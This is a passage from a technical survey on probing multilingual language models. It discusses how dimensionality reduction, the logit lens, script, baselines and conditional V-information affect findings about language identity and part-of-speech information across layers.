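Most of the ranked language directions seem to matter little for part of speech. When Liang and colleagues removed the first 100 of 768 dimensions, a linear tagger's performance across languages barely changed. It then declined almost steadily as they removed more.

A "language subspace" can also mean the region that one language's hidden states occupy. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) counts the directions needed to capture 95% of each language's hidden states in LLaMA3-8B, and finds relatively few in the first and last layers, especially for Japanese and Korean. The directions for Japanese describe how hidden states vary within Japanese, for example by topic or grammar, and need not be the ones that distinguish Japanese from Korean.

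### What to report

Anyone who reduces hidden states before probing should report, for each layer, how many components they kept and what share of the variance those components hold. Either number alone can mislead. Both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have 4,096 components, but holding 98% of the variance took 2 of them in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average cosine as well.

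Researchers should also report the score of a probe trained on the discarded components. If it is no better than chance, the reduction probably did no harm, at least for that kind of probe. A high score suggests that the reduction may have lost information, but it doesn't measure how much, because the kept components may contain the same information. The loss is the difference in V-information between the full hidden states and the reduced ones, so a researcher with enough data should also train a probe on the full states. If that probe overfits, the one trained on the discarded components may too, since it has nearly as many parameters. Both then need a weight penalty or more text.

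In the French and Finnish example, a researcher would report that PCA kept one of the two components, which held 98.8% of the variance. They would also report that the V-information about language was 0 bits in the kept component, 0.91 bits in the discarded component and 0.91 bits in the full hidden state.

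## What do probes find about language identity across the layers?

In most studies, probes identify the language of a text about as well from the middle layers of a multilingual model as from any others. Researchers often describe these models as working in three stages, in which early layers process the words of the input language, middle layers use a representation that all the languages share, and late layers turn the result back into words of one language. If the middle layers dropped the language of the text, probes for it would do badly there. One study does find a clear dip in the middle layers, and differences in design probably explain a good part of the conflict.

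The three-stage account rests mainly on measurements other than probes. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a sentence and its translation have unusually similar hidden states, especially in the middle layers. Those states are also close to the output vectors of words in the model's dominant language, which is usually English but was Chinese in a model trained mainly on Chinese. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) describes the same path from the input language to English and back. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. The model's internal features were most multilingual in layers 5 and 6, so a shared stage can arise without English.

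A probe can decode language perfectly at every layer even if translations become more similar in the middle layers. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the content of a sentence, one that is 1 for French, and one that is 1 for Finnish. In an early layer, the states for a French sentence and its Finnish translation are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. In a middle layer, the content coordinate has grown to 3, so the states are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the similarity is 0.9. The last two coordinates have not changed, so a linear probe can still use them to separate the languages without error.

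### Four probing studies

In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee probed six models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used sentences in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese, and took the hidden state of each sentence's final token. They report that accuracy rises by about 76 percentage points between the embedding layer (layer 0) and layer 1, and is above 90% from layer 1 onward.

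Their detailed results are less uniform. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy at the last layer averages 88.4% across the five languages but is only 59.2% for Chinese. MLPs beat linear probes by 4.5 points in that model, although the average gap is under a point. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a later version of the study, claims a small gap for only five of the six models.

The jump in accuracy after layer 0 may come from the choice of token. In Llama-3.1-8B and OpenMath2-8B, the layer-0 accuracy for each language is exactly 0%, 20% or 40%, and the five values add up to 100%. Five training runs would produce this pattern if the probe gave every sentence the same label within each run. The probe could do no better if every sentence ended in the same token, such as an end marker or padding, because the hidden state at layer 0 is just that token's embedding. Attention first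 brings in information from the words at layer 1. So the near-chance result at layer 0 doesn't show that the embeddings of ordinary words lack information about language.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, probed training checkpoints of BLOOM in every language found in both BLOOM's training data and OSCAR, a collection of web text. For each language, they took 100 sentences, picked one random token from each, trained a linear probe on 80 of the resulting hidden states, and tested it on the other 20.

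After 1,000 training steps, probes on BLOOM-560M identified the language well at every layer, and slightly better at the later ones. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered to about the level of the early checkpoint. BLOOM-7.1B and a small model trained for the study showed similar trends over training. In two encoder models, mBERT and XLM-R, accuracy was high at the first and last layers and lower in between.

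Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the change as compression, in which a model first stores each language separately and later merges what the languages have in common. They also looked for the neurons that best predict a concept such as "earthquake". Late in training, these neurons overlapped most across languages in layers 10 to 17, which partly coincide with the dip. But the largest change in probe accuracy was at the first layer, where the three-stage account predicts strong language identity.

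Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, conclude that these features are represented throughout the model. They probed the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in each sentence. They used 5,000 sentences for each of about 200 languages and measured performance with macro F1, which gives every language equal weight and has a maximum of 1. A linear probe scored 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. For Spanish, the probe did better in the middle layers (0.97) than at layer 1 (0.93).

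They also ran a test without a trained probe. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and checked which language's average vector each version was closest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. The languages' clusters overlapped more at layer 8 than at layer 16, so language identity was somewhat weaker at the middle layer but still easy to recover.

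The table compares these studies with the full-state probes of Holmström and colleagues, described in the previous section.

| Study | Models | Languages | Vector probed | Training sentences per language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Six models, 7–20 billion parameters | 5 | Final token | 5,000 | Near chance at layer 0, then 93–100% at layer 1 and 88–100% at the last layer |
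| Riemenschneider and Frank | BLOOM checkpoints and a small model | Those in both BLOOM's data and OSCAR | One random token | 80 | High at all layers early in training; later 57% at layer 1 and a dip in the middle |
| Holmström and colleagues | 21 models, including BLOOM | 10 | Single words | About 810 | At least 96% at every layer |
| Martins and Dunn | Llama 3.2 1B | About 200 | Average over the sentence | 4,000 | Macro F1 of 0.88–0.91 at every layer |

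### Why the results differ

Averaging hidden states over a sentence can hide a dip in single-token accuracy. Suppose the hidden states of two languages differ along one direction by twice the standard deviation of the noise in a single token. A single-token probe is then right 84% of the time. If the difference halves in the middle layers, its accuracy falls to 69%. Averaging 25 independent tokens divides the noise by five, so sentence-level accuracy falls only from almost 100% to 99.4%. Tokens in a real sentence aren't independent, so averaging reduces the noise less, but the nearly flat curve of Martins and Dunn still doesn't rule out a substantial dip in single-token accuracy. Probing the final token, as Kim and Lee did, can have a similar effect because attention can gather information from the whole sentence there.

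The number of languages also matters, because choosing among 200 languages, many of them closely related, is much harder than choosing among five. By the rough conversion into bits from the previous section, an accuracy of 95% on five languages corresponds to about 1.9 of 2.3 possible bits, while 88% on 201 languages corresponds to about 6.2 of 7.7. The fall from 0.91 to 0.88 in Llama 3.2 1B is a loss of about 0.3 bits by the same conversion.

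The training sets differ in size by a factor of 50 or more. With 80 examples per language and 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe on BLOOM-560M can overfit badly. Its training set also contains at most 80 distinct tokens per language, so many of the tokens it is tested on are new. A training set of thousands of full sentences includes nearly every common token, so a probe on an early layer can do well by memorizing which tokens belong to which language. The BLOOM probe's small training set probably contributes to its low score at the first layer.

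The most useful comparison is between the two studies that probed BLOOM. Holmström and colleagues found high accuracy at every layer of the finished models, so the middle layers still contain the information needed to separate their ten languages. Few of those ten are closely related to each other, whereas BLOOM's languages include pairs such as Hindi and Marathi. The dip could therefore mean that close relatives become harder to separate, that the probe needs more examples to find the language directions, or both. Training the BLOOM probes on more sentences and reporting which languages they confuse would help distinguish these explanations.

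Riemenschneider and Frank probed every checkpoint in the same way, so neither the design nor the small sample explains why accuracy was high at step 1,000. Something about the hidden states changed during training. If later hidden states vary more in directions unrelated to language, 80 examples would be less adequate for them, even if the V-information about language hadn't fallen. Compression would produce the same curve, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The low scores on Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B are also unexplained, as is the difference between the curves for BLOOM and for the encoder models.

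### Reading the language from the output vocabulary

Much of the evidence for an internal English stage comes from the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If $h$ is the hidden state and $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one row per token, the method computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U h)$$

and a researcher adds up the probabilities of the tokens that belong to each language. This can give a different answer from a probe on the same hidden state.

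Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state $h$ represents the concept of a flower and the second represents language, positive for French and negative for English. The output vector is (1.25, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for "fleur". While processing French text, a middle layer has the state (4, 0.25). The scores are 4.75 for "flower" and 4.25 for "fleur", so a softmax over the two words gives "flower" 62% of the probability. By the last layer, the state is (4, 2) and "fleur" has 95%. If the second coordinate is always positive for French text and negative for English text, a linear probe identifies the language perfectly at both layers. The logit lens gives English at the middle layer only because the concept coordinate adds slightly more to the score for "flower" and the language coordinate is still too small to offset this.

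In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut compared position-based and decoding methods on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The position-based method compares each new state with one Gaussian per language, like the overlap measure in the previous section. The decoding methods use the output vocabulary. For open-ended text, they decode a short continuation from an intermediate layer and pass it to an automatic language identifier.

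On exam-style questions in languages other than English, the position-based method systematically gave more probability to the language of the prompt, and less to English, than the logit lens did. The gap was especially large between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B through training, and the two kinds of method seldom indicated the same language at any stage.

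The decoding results depended on both the method and the model. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, shifted probability from English towards the language of the prompt. Researchers train this correction to predict the model's final hidden state, so the shift may reflect the language of the coming output and doesn't show that the tuned lens is more accurate. In a translation task that involved no English, Llama-2-7B often kept a fairly high probability on English words across its layers, Aya-23-8B a lower one, and Apertus-8B the lowest. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with an English bias in the early and middle layers of a Qwen model and none in BLOOM. The dip that Riemenschneider and Frank found in BLOOM is therefore unlikely to be a switch to English.

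The position-based method also has a weakness. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the Gaussians after PCA with a 98% cut, the same step that removed language identity from the middle layers of BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 in the previous section. In Apertus-8B, no language had a high probability until the late layers. The languages may be mixed in the earlier layers, or PCA may have dropped the directions that separate them. A full-state probe at those layers would help show which explanation is right.

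The methods also measure different things. A probe for language identity predicts a known fact about the input, so researchers can check its predictions. Nobody has labels for the language a model "works in" at layer 15, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which method comes closest to the model's internal computation. If a probe decodes French at the layer where the logit lens gives English, both results can be correct, because the probe identifies the language of the input and the logit lens shows which output words the hidden state makes most likely at that layer.

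### Language or script?

High probe accuracy doesn't show what the probe has detected. In Martins and Dunn's 200-language experiment, Thai scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, but it was the only language in the data written in the Thai script, so the script alone could identify it. Hindi scored between 0.74 and 0.77 because the probe confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. Script can't be the whole explanation, however, because Spanish and Portuguese scored at least 0.93 at every layer even though many other languages in the data use the Latin alphabet.

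Kim and Lee argue that models don't distinguish languages by surface script. They compared the probe's weights for each language with the model's output vectors and assigned every token to the most similar language. For Spanish, French and German, at most 2% of the tokens assigned to the language belonged to it. But they identified Spanish, French and German tokens by features such as accents, so they missed most ordinary words. For Chinese, the share was 16.4% in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.9% in models trained mainly on English. A vocabulary with more Chinese tokens would raise this share even if the assignments were random. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about script or the effect of the training data.

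Their accuracy results are more informative but hard to explain. At the last layer, Chinese was the hardest of the five languages to identify in four of the six models. If the probes relied on script, Chinese should have been the easiest, because the other four languages share an alphabet.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used a program to convert text in non-Latin scripts into the Latin alphabet, changing the script without changing the sentences. They then compared the units (neurons or sparse autoencoder features) associated with the original text and with the romanised version. To find the units associated with a language, they measured how often each unit was active in each language and selected those active mainly in a few languages.

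If these units represented the language itself, the two versions of Hindi should have shared nearly all of them. The overlap was typically below 0.3 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. Romanised text shared almost no units with English, so the Latin alphabet didn't make the models process it as English. Even romanised Hindi with and without accent marks had largely different units. The separation remained in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which could translate romanised text reasonably well, so an inability to process such text doesn't explain it.

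In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the neurons for original and romanised text peaked at a Jaccard index of about 0.3, around layer 9 of 16. Two sets of equal size with that index share 46% of their members, which is more than the term "near-disjoint" in the paper's abstract suggests. For sparse-autoencoder features, the overlap was low at every layer.

Romanisation also changes how the tokenizer splits the text, and machine-romanised Hindi with accent marks is unlike most of the Hindi that people type in Latin letters. The experiment therefore shows that the selected units depend on written form, but it does not separate the effects of script, tokenisation and how familiar the text is to the model.

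The selection method also picks out only the most selective individual units, so the comparison could miss a language direction that is spread over hundreds of weakly selective neurons and survives romanisation. A more direct test would be to train a language probe on Hindi in Devanagari and score it on romanised Hindi. If the probe still recognised Hindi, the hidden states would have to contain something about the language that both scripts share.

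In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which preserves the script and nearly all the vocabulary. Most languages kept a large part of their units. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the original and shuffled sets was often above 0.7, which means that sets of equal size shared more than 82% of their units. The sparse-autoencoder features of several Latin-script languages overlapped less, perhaps because those languages share many word pieces and local word sequences help distinguish them. On the whole, the units depend much more on which written forms occur than on their order.

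Verma and colleagues found some evidence of information beyond written form. They trained linear probes to predict properties of whole languages, such as their family or sound system, from the activity of different groups of units. The units shared by original and romanised text predicted these properties best. In the sparse-autoencoder features, language family was decodable from the early layers, and properties of the sound system mainly from the deepest ones. Each language is a single example for these probes, so the samples are small. The probes also don't show that the model depends on these units, and testing that requires interventions.

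### Controls for topic, script and vocabulary

Holmström and colleagues used parallel text to rule out differences in topic. Martins and Dunn did the same in their test with parliamentary sentences, which they repeated on transcripts of TED talks with similar results. Martins and Dunn's 200-language experiment lacks this control. Its data come mostly from news, Wikipedia and religious texts, so a language represented mainly by religious texts could be identifiable from its subject matter. Parallel text does not control for script or vocabulary, because a translation changes both.

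Even with parallel text, a result may hold for only one kind of writing. Martins and Dunn tested the averages from parliamentary text on about 70 sentences adapted from news sources, each with an introduction in clear Portuguese. At layer 8, all of them were closest to the Portuguese average. At layer 16, 97% were closest to the French average, whereas 99% of the Portuguese parliamentary sentences had been closest to the Portuguese one. The news sentences presumably differ in length as well as style, and the experiment doesn't show which is responsible. Bayazit and colleagues found much smaller effects when they compared questions from the sciences, social sciences and humanities, but these were all exam-style questions, so the comparison varied the subject more than the kind of text.

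When two languages share a script, a probe can't use the simplest shortcut, which is to tell them apart by script. Portuguese and Spanish are a hard pair to separate because they share up to 85% of their vocabulary as cognates (words with a common origin). A probe that scores high on such a pair must be using something other than script, though it may still be recognising frequent words such as Portuguese *não* or letters such as Spanish *ñ*.

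A researcher can test for this kind of recognition by removing a set of tokens from the probe's training data and scoring the probe only on those tokens. A probe that has memorised which tokens belong to which language will fail. Kim and Lee, Riemenschneider and Frank, and Martins and Dunn all divided their data by sentence, so the same tokens can occur in training and testing. The single-token design on BLOOM comes closest to this test because the probe sees so few tokens in training, and it is also the design in which the dip appeared.

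A probe tested on held-out vocabulary may classify a new token correctly even if the later layers add nothing, because tokens of the same language tend to occur together and their input embeddings may already be similar. Running the same test on the input embeddings would show how much the layers add. Attention also complicates the test on hidden states, since a held-out token's state may contain information about neighbouring tokens that the probe saw in training.

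As a stricter control, Martins and Dunn collected sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They put an unambiguous sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French before each one, then averaged only the hidden states of the ambiguous sentence. Script, vocabulary and word order were therefore the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the preceding sentence.

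Each introduction moved the hidden states towards the average for its language. The movement was largest for French, although the ambiguous sentence contained no French. It was much smaller in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Martins and Dunn take this as a sign that the first and last layers identify the string's own language more firmly. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that attention has had only one chance to bring in the context.

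They also conclude that the model tends to treat ambiguous sentences as Spanish, partly because Portuguese introductions moved these sentences more than Spanish ones did. The distances they measured are less clear. Without an introduction, 77% of the sentences were closest to the Portuguese average at layer 8, while at layer 16 about a third were closest to Spanish and the rest to French. The evidence that context has an effect is stronger. At least in Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers contain information about the language of the surrounding text that can't come from a token's spelling.

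## How much does a hidden state say about part of speech beyond the word itself?

A hidden state can help a probe predict part of speech by identifying the word, which usually determines the tag, or by carrying information about the context, which decides the remaining cases. Because a tagger that ignores context tags about 92% of words in English newspaper text correctly, high probe accuracy mostly reflects the word's identity. Researchers measure what context adds by comparing the hidden state with a baseline that is given the word but not its neighbours.

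### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the training data, so it can only guess the tag of a word that never occurs there. A one-hot vector, which has one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary and a 1 only in the coordinate for the current word, gives a probe the same information, so the probe has the same problem with new words.

A static word vector can help with new words. fastText, for example, builds its vectors partly from pieces of a word's spelling, so an unfamiliar word ending in "-ness" gets a vector close to those of other "-ness" nouns.

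The model's own input embedding is also a static vector, and is the natural baseline for comparing layers because every later layer is computed from it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a linear probe on the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and it predicted 90.8% of tags correctly.

Probing an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input alone. The probe can still do well because random vectors differ from word to word, so it can learn which vector belongs to which word. *No Training Required* (2019) tested sentence classifiers on top of random word vectors. Enlarging those vectors from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.5% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and from 72.4% to 85.0% at sorting questions by type.

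Probe results also depend on which parts of a model a study leaves untrained. Linear probes did far better on Hewitt and Liang's random layers than on Li and colleagues' random GPT-2, probably in large part because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings.

A researcher can also directly measure how much a probe relies on memorised words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (Rosa, Musil and Mareček, 2020) proposes testing the probe on two comparable sets of words, one included in its training data and one excluded from it. The memorisation effect is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. The paper's example is a part-of-speech probe on a translation model.

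Some tokens can be tagged from their form alone, and punctuation is the clearest case. It makes up about 14% of the training tokens in GUM, an English treebank. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* excludes punctuation and probes for the other 16 tags, so these easy cases don't raise the score.

### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) compared multilingual BERT with two baselines, language-specific fastText vectors and one-hot vectors, in eleven languages. For every estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on test text. The gain is the loss with a baseline minus the loss with BERT, so a positive gain means the probe extracted more information from BERT than from the baseline.

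All figures in the table are in bits. The last column is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew how often each word has each tag in the treebank.

| Language | Tag entropy | Loss, one-hot | Loss, fastText | Loss, BERT | Gain over fastText | Word ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
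| English | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.07 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
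| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

In English, the probe extracted 3.38 bits from BERT and 3.22 bits, about 95% as much, from fastText, whose vectors ignore context. BERT's largest gain over fastText, in Korean, was under 9% of the tag entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed for part-of-speech tagging is lexical, so the task is not very informative for probing contextual models.

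The conclusion is right about the total, but percentages of the total understate the contribution of context, because no representation can add information about tags that the word already determines. In English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag, and BERT removed 0.16 of them, or about 41%.

The negative gains can't be correct as statements about the information itself. The word is in principle recoverable from BERT's vector, so BERT must contain at least as much information as any word-level baseline. What the experiment measures is

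$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{mismatch}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{mismatch}_{\text{BERT}}$$

where each mismatch is a probe's excess loss over the ideal. The estimate is negative when the BERT probe falls further short of the ideal than the fastText probe does, by more than the true gain. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. The comparison may also be harder on BERT because one multilingual model is competing with a separate set of fastText vectors for each language.

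The last column of the table shows that the gains don't measure context alone. In Finnish, BERT's gain over the one-hot baseline is 0.54 bits, but the ambiguity that remains once the word is known is only 0.06 bits. Most of the gain must come from words that the one-hot probe never saw in training, for which BERT can use spelling as well as context. In Korean, even the gain over fastText is about twice the ambiguity. The ambiguity figures are too low, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, because a word that occurs only once in a treebank seems to have only one possible tag. But the Finnish gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

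Context matters more for grammatical relations, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object of a verb. For these labels, BERT improved on fastText in all eleven languages, by up to 0.55 bits in English (12% of the label entropy).

### Conditioning instead of subtracting

Subtracting two losses is misleading when the hidden state and the baseline contain different information. Suppose there are four equally common tags, so the tag entropy is 2 bits. The word determines which of two pairs the tag belongs to, and the context determines which member of that pair it is. If a hidden state contains only the context, a probe on it has a loss of 1 bit, the same as a probe on the word. Subtraction then gives a gain of zero, even though the hidden state contains all the information about the tag that the word lacks.

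Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. Let $B$ be the baseline, $X$ the hidden state and $Y$ the tag. One probe receives $B$ followed by a vector of zeros, and the other receives $B$ followed by $X$. Their best achievable losses are

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[B, 0](Y)\right]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[B, X](Y)\right]$$

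and the conditional V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B)$, is the first loss minus the second.

In the four-tag example, a linear probe that receives both the word and the context can get its loss arbitrarily close to 0. The conditional V-information is therefore 1 bit, which is the correct value.

The definition requires a two-input version of optional ignorance. For any probe in the family and any fixed value of one input, the family must also contain a probe that behaves as if that input always had that value. Linear probes again meet this condition because their weights on an input can be set to zero. An MLP whose first layer has frozen random weights generally doesn't, because that layer mixes the two inputs and later layers can't reliably separate them. When the family meets the condition, conditional V-information can't be negative, since a probe that receives $X$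 can ignore it.

Suppose the tag entropy is 3.2 bits and the best probe has a loss of 0.8 bits given the baseline, 0.4 given the hidden state and 0.3 given both. V-information is the entropy minus the loss, so it is 2.4 bits for the baseline, 2.8 for the hidden state and 2.9 for both together. Subtracting the baseline's V-information from the hidden state's gives 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4 bits. Conditioning on the baseline instead gives 2.9 − 2.4 = 0.5 bits.

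The remaining 0.1 bits are what the baseline adds for a probe that already has the hidden state. This holds in general, because subtracting one measure from the other cancels the baseline's loss:

$$\left[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)\right] - \left[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)\right]$$

$$= H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid X) \ge 0$$

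The last quantity can't be negative, because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline. In the population, conditioning therefore never gives a smaller value than subtraction. The two values are equal when the baseline adds nothing the probes can use.

If the word is recoverable from the hidden state, the hidden state's mutual information with part of speech, minus the word's, equals the conditional mutual information given the word. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for their gain, so they can describe it as conditional mutual information even though they estimate it by subtraction. The equality fails for linear probes when the hidden state contains the word in a form they can't decode.

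On a finite sample, conditioning can give a lower estimate than subtraction. A probe that receives both inputs has about twice as many weights to learn, so it can overfit more. In the experiments on ELMo by Hewitt and colleagues, subtraction gave 0.18 bits about the sentiment of a sentence at the lower layer, while conditioning gave 0.17. The true conditional value can't be smaller, so the difference must come from estimation error.

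### What conditioning changed

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang left open why part-of-speech accuracy is lower on ELMo's upper layer than on its lower one. The word is also harder to identify from the upper layer, so accuracy might have dropped because information about the word's identity was lost, rather than grammatical information about its context.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes on English text labelled with 17 part-of-speech tags, using the input embedding as the baseline. On ELMo, subtracting the baseline score gave 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper one. Conditioning on the baseline instead gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the difference between the layers was about half as large.

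The pattern is easier to see in RoBERTa because it has twelve layers above its embedding layer. The table gives losses and information in bits for selected layers.

| Layer | Loss, this layer alone | Loss, with input embedding | Gain by subtraction | Gain by conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.336 | 0.335 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
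| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.110 | 0.198 | 0.225 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The information peaks at layer 4 and then falls by a fifth when measured by subtraction, but it falls by only about 3% between layers 4 and 12 when measured by conditioning. Most of the apparent decline comes from information that the input embedding already contained, which a probe can recover by also reading the embedding. The information that the layers added remains available almost to the last layer.

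In the first row, the second probe received two copies of the input embedding, which contain no more information than one. Gaps as small as the 0.001-bit difference in that row may therefore be noise. This makes the exact layer of the conditional peak uncertain, but it doesn't affect the contrast at layer 12.

The results differ for other properties. Conditioning reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers for grammatical relations but did not remove them. It left the trends for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

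Word-level information accounts for most of the tag entropy, as Pimentel and colleagues found. The embedding leaves 0.335 bits unexplained, and RoBERTa's hidden state at layer 8 removes 0.227 of them, or about two-thirds.

Some of the 0.227 bits may not come from context, however. The gain is measured relative to what a *linear* probe can extract from the embedding, and a linear probe with 17 outputs can't store an arbitrary tag for each of thousands of words. A feedforward network in an early layer could make a word's usual tag easier to extract without using neighbouring words, and this would count as a gain. Layer 1 already has 85% of the gain at layer 8, which suggests this may be happening, although one round of attention could also explain it. Training an MLP on the input embedding would help separate these explanations. If its loss were well below 0.335 bits, part of the gain would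 be lexical.

Results on newer models are consistent with the idea that deeper layers lose information about a word's identity but keep grammatical information. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probed 25 models, up to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's dictionary form and for its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The dictionary form became harder to decode in deeper layers, most of all in Turkish, where the accuracy of linear probes fell from about 95% to 25%. Accuracy on inflection stayed near or above 90% at most depths in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, and between 80% and 90% in Turkish. But there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, so a loss of detail in the hidden states could hurt accuracy on dictionary forms much more than on inflection.

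### Why bits beyond the word differ between languages

Conditional V-information depends on how much uncertainty the baseline leaves, so it can differ between languages even if a model handles them equally well. In the treebanks that Pimentel and colleagues used, knowing the word left 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its tag in English and 0.06 bits in Finnish. If these estimates are accurate, a model that resolved every ambiguous word would add about four times as many bits in English as in Finnish.

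Garg found the same problem in a setting where the best achievable score is known. When the data changed, the gain from adding a hidden state to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the $R^2$ scale, but the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden state supplied about 95% of the possible gain both times, so the smaller gain is not evidence of a worse representation. A similar correction for part of speech would require estimating how far a sentence determines its tags, which is harder for natural text than for data generated by a researcher.

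Selectivity has a related problem. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) used an MLP with 50 hidden units to probe seven multilingual models in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. For part of speech, it measured selectivity with a control task of random tags.

These are the highest selectivity scores across the layers for four of the models, in percentage points:

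| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Hausa | Luganda | isiXhosa | Naija |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 19.1 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 21.8 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 27.0 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| AfriBERTa | 18.8 | −0.8 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 14.6 |
| AfroLM | 23.6 | 3.4 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 27.3 |

AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R-large trained further on African languages, scores higher in all six languages. The improvement is largest in Luganda, which was not in either model's training data. Aduah and Meyer suggest that knowledge carries over from related Bantu languages.

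Differences between the languages are much harder to interpret. AfriBERTa had no isiXhosa in its training data, yet its score in isiXhosa is higher than any model's score in the other five languages. This is probably because isiXhosa builds words from many prefixes and suffixes, so the test text contains many forms that were not in the probe's training data. The probe can't predict the random tags for these forms, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity. In Igbo, the probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low scores in Igbo to how little related text the models were trained on, but a control task that is easy to memorise would also lower them.

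The trend across layers has the same ambiguity. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and fell slightly at the end, from which Aduah and Meyer conclude that syntactic information is concentrated in the middle and later layers. But selectivity would also rise if the word became harder to identify in deeper layers, because control accuracy would fall even if the information about part of speech stayed constant. A probe that received the input embedding along with each layer's hidden state would better test where the information beyond the word appears.

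For named entities only, Aduah and Meyer compared probes on each of the seven trained models with probes on a copy that had random weights. Named entities often span several words, which makes a control task difficult to design. At the best layers, training improved the F1 score by 38 to 80 points, so the architecture and the tokenizer can't explain most of the performance. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because training improves the word embeddings as well as the layers above them.

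### Part of speech in sparse features

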